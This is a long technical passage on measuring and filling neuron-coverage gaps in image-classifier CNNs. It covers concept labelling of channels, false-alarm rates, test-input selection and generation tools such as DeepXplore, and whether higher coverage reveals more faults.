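SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues' method, also uses CLIP or a similar model but gives it only the cropped top images of each channel. SemanticLens averages the embeddings of these images and picks the word closest to the average, or none if no word is close enough. On ImageNet, thirty images per channel were enough for the average to stabilize.

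The tester can also search in the other direction, entering "wheelchair" to find the channels with the closest embeddings. If none is close, the network may have no channel for wheelchairs, which coverage can't reveal.

### Testing a label on new images

All these methods choose a label from images that the channel has already processed, and a label can fit those images by chance. Concept Induction adds a check with new ones. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, applied it to a ResNet50V2 that sorts photographs into ten types of scene. They examined the 64 neurons of a dense (fully connected) layer near the output:

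1. For each neuron, collect the images that bring it to at least 80% of its maximum (positives) and those that leave it at 20% or less (negatives).
2. Link the objects annotated in each image to a hierarchy of about two million classes taken from Wikipedia.
3. Have a reasoning program find the class, or combination of classes, that best separates the positives from the negatives.
4. Search Google Images for the label, and count how many of the images found activate the neuron. The label passes if at least 80% do.
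5. On images held back from step 4, use a statistical test to check whether the neuron responds more strongly to its own label than to the labels of other neurons.

The fourth step was essential. The reasoner scores a label by the share of images it sorts correctly, and every active neuron's label scored above 0.96, but only 20 neurons had labels that passed the fourth step. The label "plank, casserole" scored 0.998, yet only 3 of 80 new images activated the neuron. One likely reason for the high scores is that negatives outnumber positives. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, a label that fits no image would score 0.99.

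In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) later labelled the same network with CLIP-Dissect and with the language model GPT-4, which received the names of the objects in the images. Concept Induction produced 19 distinct labels that survived both checks, compared with 12 for GPT-4 and 5 for CLIP-Dissect. But GPT-4 had surviving labels for the most neurons, 25, compared with 19 for Concept Induction and 8 for CLIP-Dissect. The researchers also developed Concept Induction, so an independent comparison would be useful.

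The table shows what a tester needs for each method.

| Method | Images and annotation | Outside model or knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing the top images | Unlabelled reference images | A person's judgement |
| Network Dissection | Images with concepts marked pixel by pixel | None |
| CLIP-Dissect | Unlabelled images and a list of words | CLIP |
| SemanticLens | Unlabelled reference images and a list of words | CLIP or a similar model |
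| Concept Induction | Images with a list of the objects in each, and new images for every label | A class hierarchy and a reasoning program |

The check on new images doesn't depend on where the label came from, so a tester can apply it after any of these methods.

### The "snowy mountain" neuron

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) repeated the procedure with a different network, InceptionV3, and a different collection of scenes. Of the 64 neurons in the network's dense layer, 32 had labels that passed the 80% test. For 29 of these, the difference in response between target images (found by searching for the label) and other images was statistically significant. The other three were labelled "cars", "plant" and "field".

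Neuron 0 is labelled "snowy mountain". It was active on 95% of the target images and on 52.57% of the others. Suppose a test set has no snowy mountains but otherwise resembles the study's images. The chance that at least one of five photographs activates the neuron is then 1 − 0.4743⁵, or 97.6%, so the neuron will almost certainly count as covered even though none of them shows a snowy mountain.

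These figures depend on what counts as active. The 2023 study gives a threshold of 80% of the neuron's maximum, but its reported results contradict this. For the neuron labelled "cross walk", 80% of the maximum is 8.72. The study reports that 91% of the held-back target images reached that threshold, but the median output on those images was 4.13. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) lists the same percentages for several of the neurons, but as the share of images with any output above zero.

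The 2026 study most likely used a threshold of zero too. Of its held-out non-target images, 53.02% counted as activating the "snowy mountain" neuron, although the neuron's median output for them was only 0.23, compared with 5.99 for snowy mountains. The threshold therefore can't have been higher than 0.23.

With a threshold of zero, a tester learns very little from a covered neuron but much more from an idle one. If the images are independent, the probability that two photographs of snowy mountains both leave neuron 0 idle is only 0.05², or 0.25%. So if neuron 0 is idle, the test set almost certainly lacks snowy mountains.

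A higher threshold makes a covered neuron more informative. In the error-margin study, 85.0% of images without a central reservation (the strip between the two directions of a road) activated the neuron labelled "central reservation" above zero. The share fell to 58.0% above a fifth of the maximum, 19.7% above two-fifths and 2.9% above three-fifths. Even at the highest of these thresholds, about 29 of every 1,000 photographs without a central reservation would activate the neuron. The tester should compare the number of activating images with the expected number of false alarms, instead of checking only whether the neuron is covered.

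A higher threshold also makes an idle neuron less informative. The median output for crosswalks, 4.13, is 38% of that neuron's maximum. At a threshold of half the maximum, most crosswalk photographs would leave the neuron idle, so a test set with one or two crosswalks could appear to have none.

False-alarm rates can also change with the source of the images. When Dalal and colleagues repeated their measurements on photographs from the ADE20K collection, most of the rates they report fell, but some rose. With the threshold at two-fifths of the maximum activation, the crosswalk neuron's rate rose from 1.5% on web images to 9.8% on ADE20K. The tester should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on the kind of images that the test set contains.

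None of these rates applies directly to convolutional channels. Unlike a channel, a dense-layer neuron has no activation map, so a tester can't highlight the part of the image it responds to. Six of the 32 confirmed neurons are also labeled "snowy mountain", which is one of the ten classes the network distinguishes. These neurons may largely reflect the network's choice of class, and counting the images per class would show whether the test set lacks that class.

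### Polysemantic channels and shared concepts

A channel's label can be correct but incomplete. Network Dissection allows a channel to match several concepts but reports only the best match. In GoogLeNet, another image classifier, Bau and colleagues found one channel that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to jets and white ellipsoids. A photograph of a white egg might therefore cover the channel labeled "jet".

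Channels that respond to several unrelated concepts are called polysemantic. To look for them, a tester can group a channel's top images by their CLIP embeddings and label each group separately. If a polysemantic channel is idle, the test set probably contains none of its concepts, at least in a form that activates the channel strongly. If it is covered, the tester has to check the activating images to see which concept was present.

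Conversely, several channels can share one concept. In the error-margin study, three neurons labelled "skyscraper" were active on 54.9%, 70.4% and 51.6% of the images without skyscrapers. All three were active together on only 29.1% of those images, but on 95.4% of skyscraper images. Adding a fourth neuron lowered these figures to 13.1% and 80.6%. So a group can indicate a concept more reliably than any of its members. But 64 neurons form 2⁶⁴ possible groups, so Dalal and colleagues examined only neurons with related labels.

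### Measuring coverage along directions

Most coverage criteria that work by layer treat neurons as isolated units that are either on or off, as Guo and colleagues observe. If a concept involves many channels, a tester can instead measure a weighted sum of their values:

score_v(x) = v_1 r_1(x) + v_2 r_2(x) + … + v_m r_m(x)

Here r_1(x) to r_m(x) are the values of the layer's m channels on image x, each reduced to one number. The weights v_1 to v_m define a direction in the space of the layer's outputs. A single channel is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. For a set V of directions, each with its own threshold t_v, coverage becomes

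DCov(T) = |{v ∈ V : score_v(x) > t_v for some x ∈ T}| / |V|

The directions have to be chosen with care, because arbitrary ones match far fewer concepts than single channels do. When Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's conv5 with random combinations that preserved all the information, the number of distinct concepts they could match fell by 80%.

One way to find a useful direction v is to train a linear classifier to separate the layer's outputs on images with a concept from those on images without it, then use the classifier's weights as v. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than 30 such methods, describes two common versions. TCAV uses the outputs of the whole layer and needs only a yes-or-no label for each image. Net2Vec applies the classifier at each position, so it can show where the concept is, but it needs pixel-level annotation.

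In their comparison of labelling methods, Dalal and colleagues trained classifiers of this kind on all 64 neurons of the dense layer. For 69 concepts proposed by Concept Induction, linear classifiers averaged 91.5% accuracy on new images. Classifiers with curved boundaries did no better, which suggests that a direction is enough to capture most of these concepts.

However, the tester has to think of each concept in advance and collect examples of it. This works for a concept known to be important, such as wheelchairs, but it won't reveal a gap nobody expected. ACE, another method in Schwalbe's review, avoids this by cutting images into segments and grouping those that produce similar outputs. A person can then name each group.

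Sparse autoencoders also learn features without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's outputs as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active on any image, and then reconstructs the original outputs from them:

z = ReLU(W a + b),  reconstruction = D z

The list a contains the layer's outputs, and z contains the features. Training adjusts W, b and D to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping most of z at zero. Each column of D gives the direction of one feature. A tester can treat the features like channels and count those that no test image activates. Features are meant to mix fewer concepts than channels do.

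Recent evidence from vision models is encouraging but relies mostly on visual inspection. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) examined the images that most strongly activate individual features and found that they often share a recognisable concept, either within one class or across related ones. Its examples include several species of gull. The paper calls this consistency "concept coverage", which is unrelated to test coverage. People judged the top images by eye, so there is a risk of reading too much into them, as there is with channels. Features also need labels and checks on new images, and Dreyer and colleagues note that SemanticLens can label them.

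Input Domain Coverage, which Kim and colleagues describe in their review of earlier criteria, learns its features from the images instead of from the classifier. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and measures how many combinations of these numbers the tests reach. This could reveal that the tests lack kinds of images the classifier has no channel for. But it can't link a gap to a layer, and Schwalbe cautions that features learned this way don't necessarily match human concepts.

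Channels are the practical starting point for most testers because they require no further training. Directions are worth the effort when an important concept has no single reliable channel.

### What to record for each gap

Before collecting images, the tester should write down what they know about each gap. The table shows three invented entries for block 4. The reliability column gives the number of new images that activated the channel above the coverage threshold.

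| Layer | Channel | Label | Reliability | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 4 | 317 | Airplane | 46 of 50 with airplanes, 6 of 500 without | 30 training images, most of them airplanes on runways |
| Block 4 | 88 | Snow, possibly also white cloth | 31 of 50 with snow, 70 of 500 without | 22 of snow, 8 of bed sheets and tablecloths |
| Block 4 | 402 | None | Not measured | 30 training images with no obvious common content |

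Recording the counts shows how much evidence there is. Sen Sarma and colleagues held back up to 20 target images per label, and 19 activations out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 75% to nearly 100%.

The airplane entry is ready to use. The snow entry needs more work because bed sheets may also activate the channel. The tester could measure its response to them separately. Channel 402 should stay in the record without a label, since an invented name could lead the tester to look for the wrong photographs. Its example images can still help show what the test set lacks.

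## Choosing additional test inputs

A tester can fill a gap by selecting images from an existing collection, by photographing or rendering the missing concept, or by altering or generating images until the idle channel responds. All three methods take effort, and people usually have to label the images, so the tester should first decide which gaps matter most.

### Ranking the gaps

All 124 gaps in block 4 of the worked example are reachable. The tester can rank them by how relevant each gap is to the system's use, how much its channel influences the network's answers, and how reliable the channel's label is.

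The relevance of an untested concept depends on where people will use the system, which the tester can't determine from the network's activations. If a network learned about coral reefs from a large photo collection but will only sort pictures of roads, the tester can ignore a coral channel that the test inputs don't activate.

To measure a channel's influence, the tester sets it to zero on the reference images that activate it and counts how often the network's answer changes. The tester should leave other images out of this count, because setting a channel that is active on one image in a thousand to zero can change at most 0.1% of all answers, even if it changes the answer on every image that activates the channel. The tester should set channels that share a concept to zero together, because five other airplane channels may make up for the loss of one.

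The label's reliability mainly affects how the tester can fill the gap. Searching for photographs of airplanes makes sense only if the label "airplane" is right, but selecting images by activation works without a label.

The table shows invented values for six gaps, three of them from the earlier record. The last column gives the share of activating reference images whose predicted class changes when the channel is set to zero.

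| Gap | Channel | Label | New images of the concept that activate it | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 317 | Airplane | 46 of 50 | 18% |
| b | 145 | Windsock | 38 of 50 | 2% |
| c | 88 | Snow, possibly also white cloth | 31 of 50 | 11% |
| d | 230 | Bicycle | 44 of 50 | 7% |
| e | 61 | Dog | 47 of 50 | 1% |
| f | 402 | None | Not measured | 14% |

If all six gaps are relevant, their order by influence is a, f, c, d, b, e. Channel 402 ranks second, but nobody knows what it responds to, so the tester will have to choose inputs for it by measuring how much they activate it.

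### Selecting from a candidate pool

A candidate pool is a collection of images, often unlabelled, from which the tester can draw new tests. Guo and colleagues describe a way to reduce labelling costs in which software ranks the images by how much coverage they would add, and people label only the ones it selects. The tester can't simply reuse the training images that activate each gap, because the network has already learned from them.

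A greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the image that fills the most remaining gaps:

```
for each image x in the pool:
    A[x] = gaps that x activates above the threshold
for each gap g:
    need[g] = number of images wanted

repeat:
    gain[x] = sum of weight[g] over gaps g in A[x] with need[g] > 0
    x = unused image with the highest gain
    stop if no image is left or the gain is 0
    add x to the selection
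    reduce need[g] by 1 for each gap g in A[x] with need[g] > 0
```

Suppose the pool contains four images. Image 1, a snowy airfield, activates gaps a, b and c. Image 2, a bicycle in the snow, activates c and d. Image 3, a dog beside a bicycle, activates d and e. Image 4, a market stall, activates f. If the tester wants one image per gap and gives every gap a weight of 1, the gains are as follows.

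| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Image 1 |
| Step 2 | – | 1 | 2 | 1 | Image 3 |
| Step 3 | – | 0 | – | 1 | Image 4 |

The algorithm leaves out image 2 because images 1 and 3 already cover the gaps it would fill. If the tester uses the influence values as weights instead, image 1 still comes first, with a gain of 18 + 2 + 11 = 31. Image 4 comes next with 14, ahead of image 3 with 8. This order is better if the tester can label only two images.

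The greedy algorithm doesn't always select the fewest images possible. If one image activates gaps a, b, c and d, another activates a, b and e, and a third activates c, d and f, the algorithm picks the first image and then has to add the other two to cover e and f, although those two alone would have covered all six gaps. If no image activates more than ten gaps, the algorithm selects at most about three times the minimum number of images. It is fast even for a large pool.

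One image per gap is rarely enough, partly because the image may not contain the concept. The airplane channel was active on 46 of 50 images with airplanes and 6 of 500 without. In a pool of 10,000 images, ten of which show airplanes, it should be active on about nine of those ten and about 120 others. Only about 7% of the images that activate the channel would therefore show an airplane. Raising the threshold or starting with the strongest activations should improve this share, but a person still has to check the images.

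A single image is also poor evidence about accuracy. If the network misclassifies 10% of photographs of airfields with airplanes, testing one such photograph has a 10% chance of revealing an error. The chance of finding at least one error rises to 41% with five photographs and 96% with 30.

Greedy selection also favours images that show many concepts at once. If the network misclassifies the snowy airfield, the tester can't tell whether the airplane, the windsock or the snow is responsible. Images that show these concepts separately would help, which is another reason to ask for several images per gap. The images should come from different places and cameras.

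If the tester asks for two images per gap in the small example, the algorithm selects all four images, including image 2, but a, b, e and f still have only one each because the pool is too small. To get 30 candidates for a channel that is active on 0.01% of images, the tester needs a pool of about 300,000 images. Running that many images through a network is feasible, but if most candidates are false alarms, it may be easier to look for the concept directly.

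### Collecting or rendering a named concept

If a gap has a reliable label, the tester can search a photo library for that label or take new photographs. The new images should vary in background, lighting and viewpoint, because photographs showing airplanes only against a blue sky would leave parked airplanes untested.

A simulator is useful for concepts that are rare or dangerous to photograph, and it can change one thing in a scene while keeping the rest the same. In *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving by Extraction of Object-Level Annotations*, Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila (2021) used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to test how well a network finds pedestrians. They added a sensor that identifies the digital model used for each visible pedestrian, so that they could record attributes such as age, clothing colour and position for every image.

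The network, DeepLabv3+, assigns a class to every pixel, so it isn't an image classifier, but the test design would work for one. Gannamaneni and colleagues generated 10,099 images of a small simulated town. They trained the network five times on 7,394 of them, starting from different random weights each time. For each trained network, they measured the overlap (IoU) between the pixels it marked as pedestrian and the actual pedestrian pixels.

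In one test set of 2,046 images, only a single pedestrian's position and orientation changed. The pedestrian stood 10 to 35 metres ahead of the car and up to 6 metres to its left or 7 metres to its right. IoU was generally higher when the pedestrian was closer to the car, but lower when the pedestrian was 6 metres or more to the right. The researchers suggest that this may be because the pedestrian stood on grass there, while those in the training images were mostly on pavements and crossings.

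Another test set of 181 images showed a pedestrian always 12 metres ahead, using all 26 of CARLA's pedestrian models (20 adults and six children). IoU varied between pedestrian models, and how often each one appeared in the training data didn't fully explain the differences. Model 8 appeared much less often than model 26 but had a comparable IoU. Model 12, a child, appeared about as often as model 26, an adult, but had a lower IoU.

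The researchers then repeated the test at night, although the training data had no night scenes. IoU fell for every model, by varying amounts, and was below 5% for all the children, even though the pedestrians stood under a streetlight. A single average over day and night would have hidden this. In *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, a Lamarr Institute article about the same work, Gannamaneni gives this as the main reason for reporting performance separately for each attribute.

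A controlled test can still point to the wrong cause. The child models are about half as tall as the adults, so the network may have trouble with small figures rather than children. To check which it is, a tester could place a child close enough to look as tall as an adult farther away. The Lamarr Institute article also warns that location, contrast and occlusion may together cause a failure that none would cause alone.

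Gannamaneni and colleagues think there may be too many relevant attributes to test them all. A ranked list of gaps could help a tester choose which ones to test. For the airplane gap, the tester would render the same airfields with and without an airplane and check both the channel and the network's answer. If the channel becomes active and the answer changes from "airfield" to something else, the airplane is the likely cause, since nothing else in the scene has changed.

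A classifier trained on photographs may respond differently to rendered images, whatever they show. The tester should therefore also render some concepts that the test set already covers and compare the results with those for real photographs. The CARLA experiments avoided this problem because their training and test images came from the same simulator.

### Altering images to activate idle neurons

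The most common automated approach starts with existing images, called seeds, and changes them step by step. As Guo and colleagues describe it, software measures the coverage of the changed images and uses the result to decide which seeds to change next and how.

*DeepXplore*, the tool for which Pei and colleagues developed neuron coverage, changes a seed with two aims: to activate an idle neuron and to make several networks disagree. It needs at least two networks trained for the same task. All of them must initially assign the seed to the same class, c. The tool then picks one network, j, and one idle neuron, n, at random, and tries to maximise

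objective(x) = Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x)

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c for image x, and f_n(x) is the output of the idle neuron. The objective rises if network j assigns class c a lower probability, if the other networks assign it a higher one, or if the neuron's output increases. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weights of these three terms.

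For example, suppose three networks give a picture of a car probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90 for "car", and the idle neuron outputs 0.2. If the tool picks the third network and uses λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.5, the objective is 0.95 + 0.90 − 1 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.05. If a changed version of the picture gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30 and a neuron output of 0.6, the objective rises to 1.75, and the third network may now choose another class.

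To find such a change, the tool calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel affects the objective. It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the objective, and repeats this until the networks disagree. It stops there even if the chosen neuron is still inactive. The tool then saves the image, updates the coverage and moves to the next seed, continuing until coverage reaches the level the tester chose.

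When the networks disagree about an image, at least one of them is probably wrong, so the tool can find faults without anyone labeling the images. In one example, a steering network correctly turned left on a road scene but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. However, the tool can't detect an error that all the networks make.

*DeepXplore* produced about one such image per second on a laptop. On average, its images reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of randomly picked images, and 33.2% higher than adversarial ones.

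The images do little to fill a gap such as the airplane channel. To keep the results realistic, Pei and colleagues allowed only three kinds of change: making the whole picture lighter or darker, altering a single rectangle, or adding many tiny black patches like dirt on a lens. Darkening a picture of an empty runway or adding dirt to it doesn't put an airplane in it. If the airplane channel becomes active after such a change, coverage rises even though the concept is still missing from the test set.

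In *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing*, Huang, Sun and colleagues try to make this process easier to understand. Fuzzing means testing software with large numbers of altered inputs. Their tool, NSGen, identifies the neurons critical to a decision, describes in words what each responds to, and links the descriptions into a "decision path". It uses these paths to measure how similar an altered image is to the original, then uses that similarity to guide further changes.

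Huang and colleagues tested NSGen on three networks (VGG16 with batch normalisation, ResNet50 and MobileNet_v2) and four image collections, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. NSGen triggered 21.4% to 61.2% more faults than the best of 12 existing coverage criteria. The descriptions could help a tester identify the features involved in a fault. But the faults come from altered versions of existing images, so a higher count doesn't show that the images contain new concepts.

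### Targeting the most important features

*DeepXplore* picks idle neurons at random, so it may spend as much time on unimportant neurons as on influential ones. *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks* (Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) gives priority to more important features. It builds on the Bayesian-network method, in which a feature summarises many neurons of a layer and coverage counts the intervals of the feature's range that the tests reach.

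To weight the features, the researchers disturb one feature at a time and measure how far the probabilities in the Bayesian network move from their original values. Dividing each distance by the sum of all the distances gives weights that add up to 1:

w_f = d_f / Σ d

Here d_f is the distance for feature f. The result depends on the distance measure. In her doctoral thesis, *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction*, Alshareef (2023) therefore compares the rankings with a more direct measure, the share of test images whose predicted class changes when the feature is disturbed. She prefers distance measures that rank the features much as this share does. But the predictions come from the Bayesian network, so the comparison doesn't directly show a feature's effect on the original network.

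The weighted coverage is then

WFCov(T) = Σ_f w_f × (intervals of f with probability at least ε) / (intervals of f)

The tool starts with 10 or 100 correctly classified images and lists the intervals that they don't reach. It selects the interval whose feature has the highest weight, and an image whose value for that feature is close to the interval. It then solves an optimisation problem to find the smallest change to the pixels that should move the value into the interval.

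If the new image is close enough to the original and the network gives both the same class, the tool adds it to the test set. If the class is different, the tool records the image as adversarial. It repeats the procedure up to 100 times.

Alshareef and colleagues tested the method on three layers in each of two convolutional networks. One network classifies small pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST (89.03% accuracy), and the other classifies CIFAR-10 images (81.00%). The table shows the only clothing example for which they give detailed figures, which starts from ten images.

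| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Initial coverage | 80.95% | 84.09% |
| Final coverage | 84.13% | 89.64% |
| New intervals reached | 2 | 3 |
| New test images | 25 | 27 |
| Adversarial images | 1 | 3 |

The final percentages aren't directly comparable, because the weights change how many points an interval is worth. The unweighted figures match a total of 63 intervals worth 1.59 points each. The weighted run reached three intervals, two worth 1.59 points and one worth 2.37. Most of its extra gain therefore came from reaching one more interval, and only 0.8 points came from the weights. A difference of one interval in a single pair of runs could easily be due to chance.

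Across all the settings, weighted coverage generally rose more than the combined unweighted measure, but only 10% to 60% of the attempts produced a new test image. After 100 attempts, 254 of the 256 unweighted runs had not reached full coverage.

Weighting is still useful for selecting real photographs, as in the greedy example. The tool's generated images are less useful because they have to stay close to existing ones, so they are unlikely to show a new object.

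### Generating new images

Generative models can add objects that the seed images lack. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) contrasts pixel changes with generative models, which learn what the images in a collection look like and produce new ones from a compressed representation. Its method, HyNeA, uses a diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise step by step. The tester can control the content without collecting a special data set for each kind of change.

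*DEXTER* (2025) comes closer to what a tester with a list of idle channels needs. It adjusts the words of a text prompt so that the image generator Stable Diffusion produces a picture that strongly activates chosen neurons, including ones in intermediate layers. A tester could apply this to channel 402, which has no label, and read the resulting prompt for a clue to what the channel responds to. The tester would still need to check that clue against real photographs, since the method rewards any picture that activates the channel.

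Other generators are harder to direct at a particular coverage gap. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes LATTE, a method that moves the compressed representation of a seed image towards examples from other classes and turns the result back into an image. LATTE doesn't use the network's internal activations, so the tester would have to run its images through the network to see which gaps they fill. In tests on five data sets and ten networks, it exposed more faults and more varied behaviour than comparable generators. Many of its images stayed close to their seeds according to a measure of semantic drift, so the original labels are more likely to still apply, but this closeness also limits how much new content the images can have.

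A generated picture can also show the right concept without activating the channel. Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, compared 793 photographs of scenes with generated versions. They generated one set from text naming the scene and its annotated objects, and another from the same text plus the original photograph. They then measured the 64 neurons in the last dense layer of an InceptionV3 network, including 25 with confirmed concept labels.

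Of those 25 neurons, 16 responded less on average to the images generated from text, and 21 responded less to the images based on photographs. When a neuron's label matched an object in the photograph, the real image produced the higher value in 65.7% of comparisons with the text-based images and 74.0% of comparisons with the photograph-based ones.

The study's comparison of photographs with generated images is less informative than the large gap in scores suggests. The researchers counted the neurons that each photograph activated to at least 80% of their maximum, then checked how many of those neurons the generated version activated to the same level. The average was 0.803 neurons for photographs, 0.057 for the text-based images and 0.158 for the photograph-based ones. A generated version could never score higher than its photograph, because the count included only neurons that the photograph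 had already activated. Even a second photograph of the same scene would probably have scored lower.

Poor image quality may explain part of the difference between real and generated images. Some generated versions were visibly distorted, and strong blurring of real photographs also changed the activations, but moderate JPEG compression and mild blurring didn't fully reproduce the pattern. The generator may also have left out or altered some objects in the prompt.

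A tester who generates 30 images of airplanes and finds the channel inactive on most of them shouldn't conclude that the label is wrong. To check whether the generated images are the problem, the tester could generate images of a concept that real test photographs already cover and see whether they activate that concept's channel as strongly as the photographs do. If they don't, real images are a better choice.

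### Checking that the concept is present

The opposite error occurs when an image activates the channel without containing the concept. It is a particular risk when software searches for images that produce high activation. In VGG-16, the patch of 196 by 196 pixels behind each value in conv5_3 contains 115,248 numbers. Suppose these numbers run from 0 to 1, and changing any one of them by 0.01 raises the channel's output by an average of 0.00005. If the effects add up, changing all the numbers together raises the output by about 5.8, although a person would hardly notice the difference in the image.

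The simplest check is to ask a person who doesn't know the channel's label what the image contains. The tester can then highlight the channel's active region, as with the reference images, to see whether it lies on the airplane.

The tester can also paint over the airplane with a plausible background. The channel should become much less active if it was responding to the airplane, and stay active otherwise. The tester can also check other channels with the same label. A real airplane should activate several of them, whereas an image altered to activate one channel may activate only that one.

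Mild compression or a shift of a few pixels may remove a fine pattern while leaving an airplane intact. A drop in activation after either change doesn't prove that the original response was artificial, because Sen Sarma and colleagues found that JPEG compression also affected some strongly activated neurons on real images. This check therefore needs a comparison with real photographs of the concept.

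Images that fail these checks can still reveal faults, such as sensitivity to dirt on the lens. The tester should keep them in a separate set and not count them as filling the gap. Separating them also limits the damage if the alterations made the images unnatural, which can happen when software alters images to raise coverage.

### Labelling the images and measuring accuracy

People should label the new images without seeing the network's answers, which might influence them. They should record the correct class and whether the missing concept is present. If an airfield is so obscured that two people disagree about it, the tester should leave that image out, since an "error" on it would mean little.

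The new images must stay out of the training data. Gannamaneni and colleagues warn that adding failed test scenes to the training set would correct those failures but make the next test result invalid. If the network fails on airfields with airplanes, the developers should collect similar photographs for training and keep the original ones for testing. Pei and colleagues retrained networks on images from *DeepXplore*, which raised accuracy by up to 3%, but images used this way can no longer serve as independent tests.

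The tester should report accuracy on the new images separately. Suppose a network gets 9,000 of 10,000 original test images right, but only 60 of 100 new ones. Its overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.7%, which hides the 60% accuracy on the new images. The combined figure is also hard to interpret because the tester deliberately chose unusual images, which may be more or less common in actual use than in the combined test set.

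Testers should also report accuracy for each concept and compare it with accuracy on images of the same class that lack the concept. If the network correctly classifies 18 of 30 airfield images with airplanes, its accuracy is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 41% to 77%. An accuracy of 90% on a large set of airfield images without airplanes would still be clearly higher.

### Recalculating the profile and deciding when to stop

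The tester then recalculates the layer profile for the enlarged test set, using the same layers, scaling and threshold as before. If the new images fill 90 of the 124 gaps in block 4, for example, the block's corrected coverage rises from 338 of 462 reachable channels (73.2%) to 428 (92.6%). For gaps with a label, the tester should count only images in which a person has confirmed the concept. Otherwise, false alarms could account for much of the increase.

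According to Guo and colleagues, automated testing usually stops when coverage reaches a chosen threshold or the computing budget runs out. A coverage threshold alone is a poor rule for finding missing concepts, because a tester could reach 95% by filling the easy gaps and leave the airplane channel, the most influential one, uncovered.

It is better to decide separately for each gap when to stop. If the gap has a concept label, the tester can stop once, for example, 30 images are confirmed to show the concept. If it has no label, 30 varied images that activate the channel would be a reasonable substitute. The tester can also stop after searching a fixed number of images without success. If none of 100,000 images chosen independently from a pool activates the channel, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.003% of the images in the pool do. This is reassuring only if the pool resembles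 the images the system will process.

The process ends when every relevant gap has met one of these conditions or the budget runs out. Working through the gaps in order of influence ensures that any left over when the budget runs out are the least influential. The tester should list these with the test results, along with any gaps for which the search failed, so that users know which concepts remain untested.

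## Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Filling gaps in coverage takes time, so testers need to know what higher coverage achieves. Researchers have made three claims: coverage falls when a test set lacks some kind of input, tests with higher coverage reveal more faults, and retraining a network on images that raise coverage improves the network. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, coverage might reliably fall when a test set has no airplanes, even if the network correctly classifies every image of an airfield with an airplane. Adding such images would reveal no faults, although it would show that the network can handle airplanes.

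The studies also define faults differently. Most use adversarial images, a few use ordinary images that the network misclassifies, and one uses defects that the researchers planted.

### Whether coverage registers missing kinds of input

Usman and colleagues tested this claim by leaving whole classes out of test sets. They drew six sets of 800 MNIST test images, containing 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 or all 10 digits. They measured each set's coverage of a small convolutional network under 14 settings: neuron coverage at four thresholds, four versions of MC/DC, and six settings of the criteria that use value ranges or rankings.

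The set with all ten digits had the highest coverage in 11 of the 14 settings. The other three settings gave the same value for every set. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 was 100% even with a single digit, and two versions of MC/DC stayed at 0%. The network's accuracy was between 95.9% and 97.5% on all six sets, so accuracy alone wouldn't have shown that digits were missing.

Despite these results, Usman and colleagues conclude that many structural criteria are insensitive to this kind of diversity. That seems too pessimistic for this experiment, but the 11 positive results are also weaker than they look because, to compare the criteria, the researchers divided each increase in coverage by the difference between that criterion's largest and smallest increases. On this scale, a rise from 60% to 61% looks the same as a rise from 60% to 90%.

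The 11 settings aren't 11 independent confirmations either, because many criteria rise and fall together. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, found positive correlations between neuron coverage, KMNC and TKNC across many networks.

Another experiment by Usman and colleagues is closer to the problem of a missing concept, although they designed it to study faults. They added a small white square to the corner of 600 of the 60,000 MNIST training images, so that the network learned to classify any digit with the square as a 7. The network classified 98.63% of ordinary test images correctly but only 10.38% of those with the square, about the share of sevens in MNIST. The researchers then replaced up to 100 of 1,000 ordinary test images with images that had the square.

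The square is a new visible feature that alters the network's prediction, but neuron coverage barely changed. At a threshold of 0.5, it fell slightly. KMNC, NBC and SNAC rose, as did one of the two TKNC settings. Neuron coverage may have changed so little because the square has the same white areas and sharp edges as the digits, and ordinary sevens already activate the relevant neurons in later layers. As with the red-nosed clown, an input can be new to the test set and cause an error without activating any new neurons.

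Neither experiment shows whether coverage of the late layers reveals a missing concept, because Usman and colleagues measured coverage across the whole network. A tester can also spot a missing digit by checking the labels, without measuring coverage.

A more direct test would remove a known concept and keep the classes the same. Suppose a test set has 500 images of airfields, 30 of them with airplanes. The researcher replaces those 30 with airfield images that have no airplanes and recalculates the coverage of every layer. For each of 19 controls, the researcher starts from the original set and replaces a different random selection of 30 airplane-free airfield images with new ones that also have no airplanes. If removing the airplanes had no more effect than these replacements, the probability that it would lower the last layer's coverage more than all 19 controls would be 1 in 20.

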